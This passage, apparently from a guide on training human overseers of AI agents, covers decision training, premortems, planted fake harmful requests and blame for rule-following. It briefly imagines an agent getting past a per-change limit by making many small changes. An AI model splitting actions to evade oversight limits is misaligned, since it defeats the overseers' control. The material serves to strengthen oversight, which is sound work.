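These results show that an hour of training can change how experienced people work, at least for the rest of the day. The researchers did not measure whether commanders rescued people sooner or exposed crews to less danger, so we don't know whether the training improved their decisions. The trained commanders had also just practiced answering the questions aloud, so they may have been voicing plans that the other group made silently. That would still be useful, because a crew can't follow or challenge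 a plan it hasn't heard.

The question about benefits and risks had the least effect. Commanders who had practiced it mentioned benefits or risks an average of 2.4 times in the virtual incidents, compared with 1.3 times in the standard group, but this difference was not statistically significant either. This question may be the most important of the three for someone deciding whether to stop an AI agent. It might work better with numbers, such as how much disruption a needless stop would cause and how much harm a justified stop would prevent.

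The question about expectations suits overseers particularly well. Before approving a request, the engineer could say, "The agent should read about 50 order records and change none." If the agent then reads 5,000, the engineer has a clear reason to stop it.

### Training with surprises and with experts' answers

Trainees who know what is coming don't learn to notice that something is wrong. In a 2018 simulator study, Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained on varied, unpredictable problems handled a surprise better than pilots whose training had been predictable. This supports Hawley and Mares's proposal that instructors of missile crews keep replacing the training scenarios. An employer could do the same with old agent logs, mixing harmless and harmful requests without telling trainees how many of each to expect.

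Another method, ShadowBox, lets people learn from experts without the experts being present. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, they choose or rank the options and write their reasons, then see what a panel of experts chose and why. The aim is to learn what the experts noticed, which is often more useful than knowing their answer. The Patriot course that Graves and colleagues tested worked in a similar way.

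This approach makes sense if people can learn from cases they have only imagined. Kahneman and Klein think fire commanders do, building up patterns over years of thinking and talking about fires as well as fighting them. But someone can agree with the expert panel and still be wrong, especially if the panel's knowledge of agents is out of date.

ShadowBox is also sold by a company that Gary Klein founded. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* promotes the method without reporting any trial of it. The primer also states that expert chess players often play just as well when they play fast, although even grandmasters make bigger errors in fast games than in slow ones. A buyer should ask for results on real decisions, or run a small trial with half of its overseers.

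### Premortems

A premortem, another of Klein's methods, helps a team find weaknesses in a plan before anyone uses it. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each person independently writes down reasons for the failure for a few minutes, and then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered every list. The team uses the reasons to improve the plan.

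A premortem counters social pressure as much as errors in thinking. Someone who might look disloyal for raising doubts in an ordinary meeting looks clever in a premortem for having the most worrying idea. Having participants write down their ideas alone first also keeps the most senior person from steering everyone else.

The night-shift team could hold a premortem during the day. They would imagine that it is nine in the morning and an agent has destroyed the order records, even though the engineer followed every rule, and then ask what happened. Someone might suggest that the agent made hundreds of small changes, each below the limit. The team could then add a stop condition for the total number of changes. A premortem lets experts use their judgment to improve a procedure when nobody is in a hurry.

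A premortem identifies possible causes of failure but not how likely each one is. A vivid story about a rogue agent may get more attention than a dull one about an expired password. A premortem also can't reveal a danger that nobody on the team can imagine, so it reduces the number of novel situations but does not eliminate them.

### Planted failures with immediate feedback

Real threats are rare, so airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. Screeners find out right away whether they caught the fake. An employer could likewise plant fake requests among an AI's permission prompts, as long as approving one can't trigger any real action.

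At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's study, a reviewer who sees one harmful request every 10 working days catches about 3 of the 25 they see in 250 working days. If the employer plants one harmful request a day, the reviewer gets 250 more chances to learn in that time. At the same rate, they would catch 34 of these and immediately find out about the 216 they missed, which should improve their detection rate.

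The employer also learns the reviewer's detection rate, which it otherwise wouldn't know. After 250 planted requests, it would know the rate to within about 4 percentage points. It could use this rate, instead of seniority or confidence, to decide who may waive a stop.

Planted failures have their own risks:

- Reviewers may learn to recognize the fakes instead of the danger, especially if one person writes them all.
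- A reviewer who meets a real attack may think it is a test and respond too casually. The response to both should therefore be identical until the reviewer has finished it.
- One planted request a day makes harmful-looking requests about 11 times as common as before, so reviewers may start refusing too many good ones. The employer should measure needless refusals as well as catches.

There is little direct evidence yet on training people to check AI output. In the closest study, by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects once they had seen their earlier results. But everyone received this feedback and the study lasted only six tasks, so it can't show how much the feedback helped or whether the improvement would last through a month of routine work. An employer with enough reviewers could find out by giving only half of them immediate feedback on planted failures,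 then comparing the two groups' detection rates a few months later.

### How skill decays

People lose skills they don't use, and AI agents take over much of the work that kept those skills in practice. An engineer who repaired the company's software every week might do so only twice a year once agents handle most of the repairs. Yet knowing the software seems to help people find an agent's hidden mistakes more than experience with agents does. An employer that relies on veterans may have good overseers for a few years and then have nobody to replace them.

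Engineers could keep doing some repairs by hand. If agents handle 40 a week, reserving 1 in 20 for engineers would give them two. This slows the work a little, but beginners need the practice even more than veterans do, because they never had years of it.

Decision training also needs repeating. Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested their commanders within an hour of training, so their study did not measure whether the effect lasted through the following year. The NFCC recommended using the three questions at every kind of incident, so that they would become habitual before a commander needed them in a crisis. An overseer can likewise practice by saying what they expect to happen before approving a routine request, when a mistake in using the method does little harm.

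Full-scale exercises give people little practice at making decisions, because they spend most of the time carrying them out. *Command decisions*, an article on fire officers' training, points out that brigades did not train decision-making separately, which limited how many decisions officers practiced. AI overseers could instead practice deciding at a desk, working through 20 recorded requests in an hour with feedback after each one.

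People also forget fixed responses they don't practice. Someone who has never used the stop button may not remember what it does to a half-finished change, so teams should practice stopping and restarting agents on a copy of the live system. An employer can also require overseers to go back to following the procedure if they haven't passed a test with planted failures in the past six months, or since the agents last changed.

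### Blame for breaking a rule and for following a bad one

Overseers also learn from what happens to colleagues who make mistakes. Suppose an engineer faces a 40% chance of a bad outcome if she follows the procedure and a 10% chance if she departs from it, so she should depart. If managers blame people five times as harshly for a bad departure, she can expect 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units of blame for following the procedure and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for departing. She then has an incentive to follow the procedure, even though it is four times as likely to end badly.

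Managers may be this harsh unintentionally. The London Fire Brigade warns its commanders about omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. The NFCC describes a related problem, decision inertia, in which a commander keeps deliberating for fear of the consequences of acting or not acting.

Written reasons can protect people who made a sensible decision that turned out badly, but a decision log may also become evidence against its author. Under London Fire Brigade's 2017 policy *Recording decisions at incidents*, records were particularly important when someone had departed from a procedure or an inquest or public inquiry was likely. A commander who expects lawyers to read the log has a reason to write defensively, or to stick to the procedure to avoid the extra paperwork. An employer can reduce this effect by keeping the reviews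 it uses to improve its rules separate from disciplinary cases, though it can't promise that a court will never see the records.

A fair reviewer would ask what the overseer knew at the time, whether a colleague could check their reason for departing from procedure, and whether they went further than necessary. The reviewer would not start from the outcome, because an engineer who approved a risky change without reading it deserves criticism even if nothing went wrong.

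An employer that reviews only departures from a procedure will miss harm caused by following it. The employer should also review a random sample of cases in which people followed the procedure, and name someone responsible for each rule and for fixing it. When a bad rule causes harm, most of the blame belongs with whoever wrote it or ignored complaints about it. An overseer who knew that following the rule would cause harm and could safely have paused the agent shares some of that blame, but one who had no power to stop the agent does not. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

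Employers are also accountable for preparing their overseers. *Command decisions* predicts that after a questionable decision at a fire, a barrister will ask how the brigade trained its officers to make decisions. A company whose engineer approved a disastrous change could face the same question, and a record of the engineer clicking "approve" 10,000 times before would not be good evidence of training.
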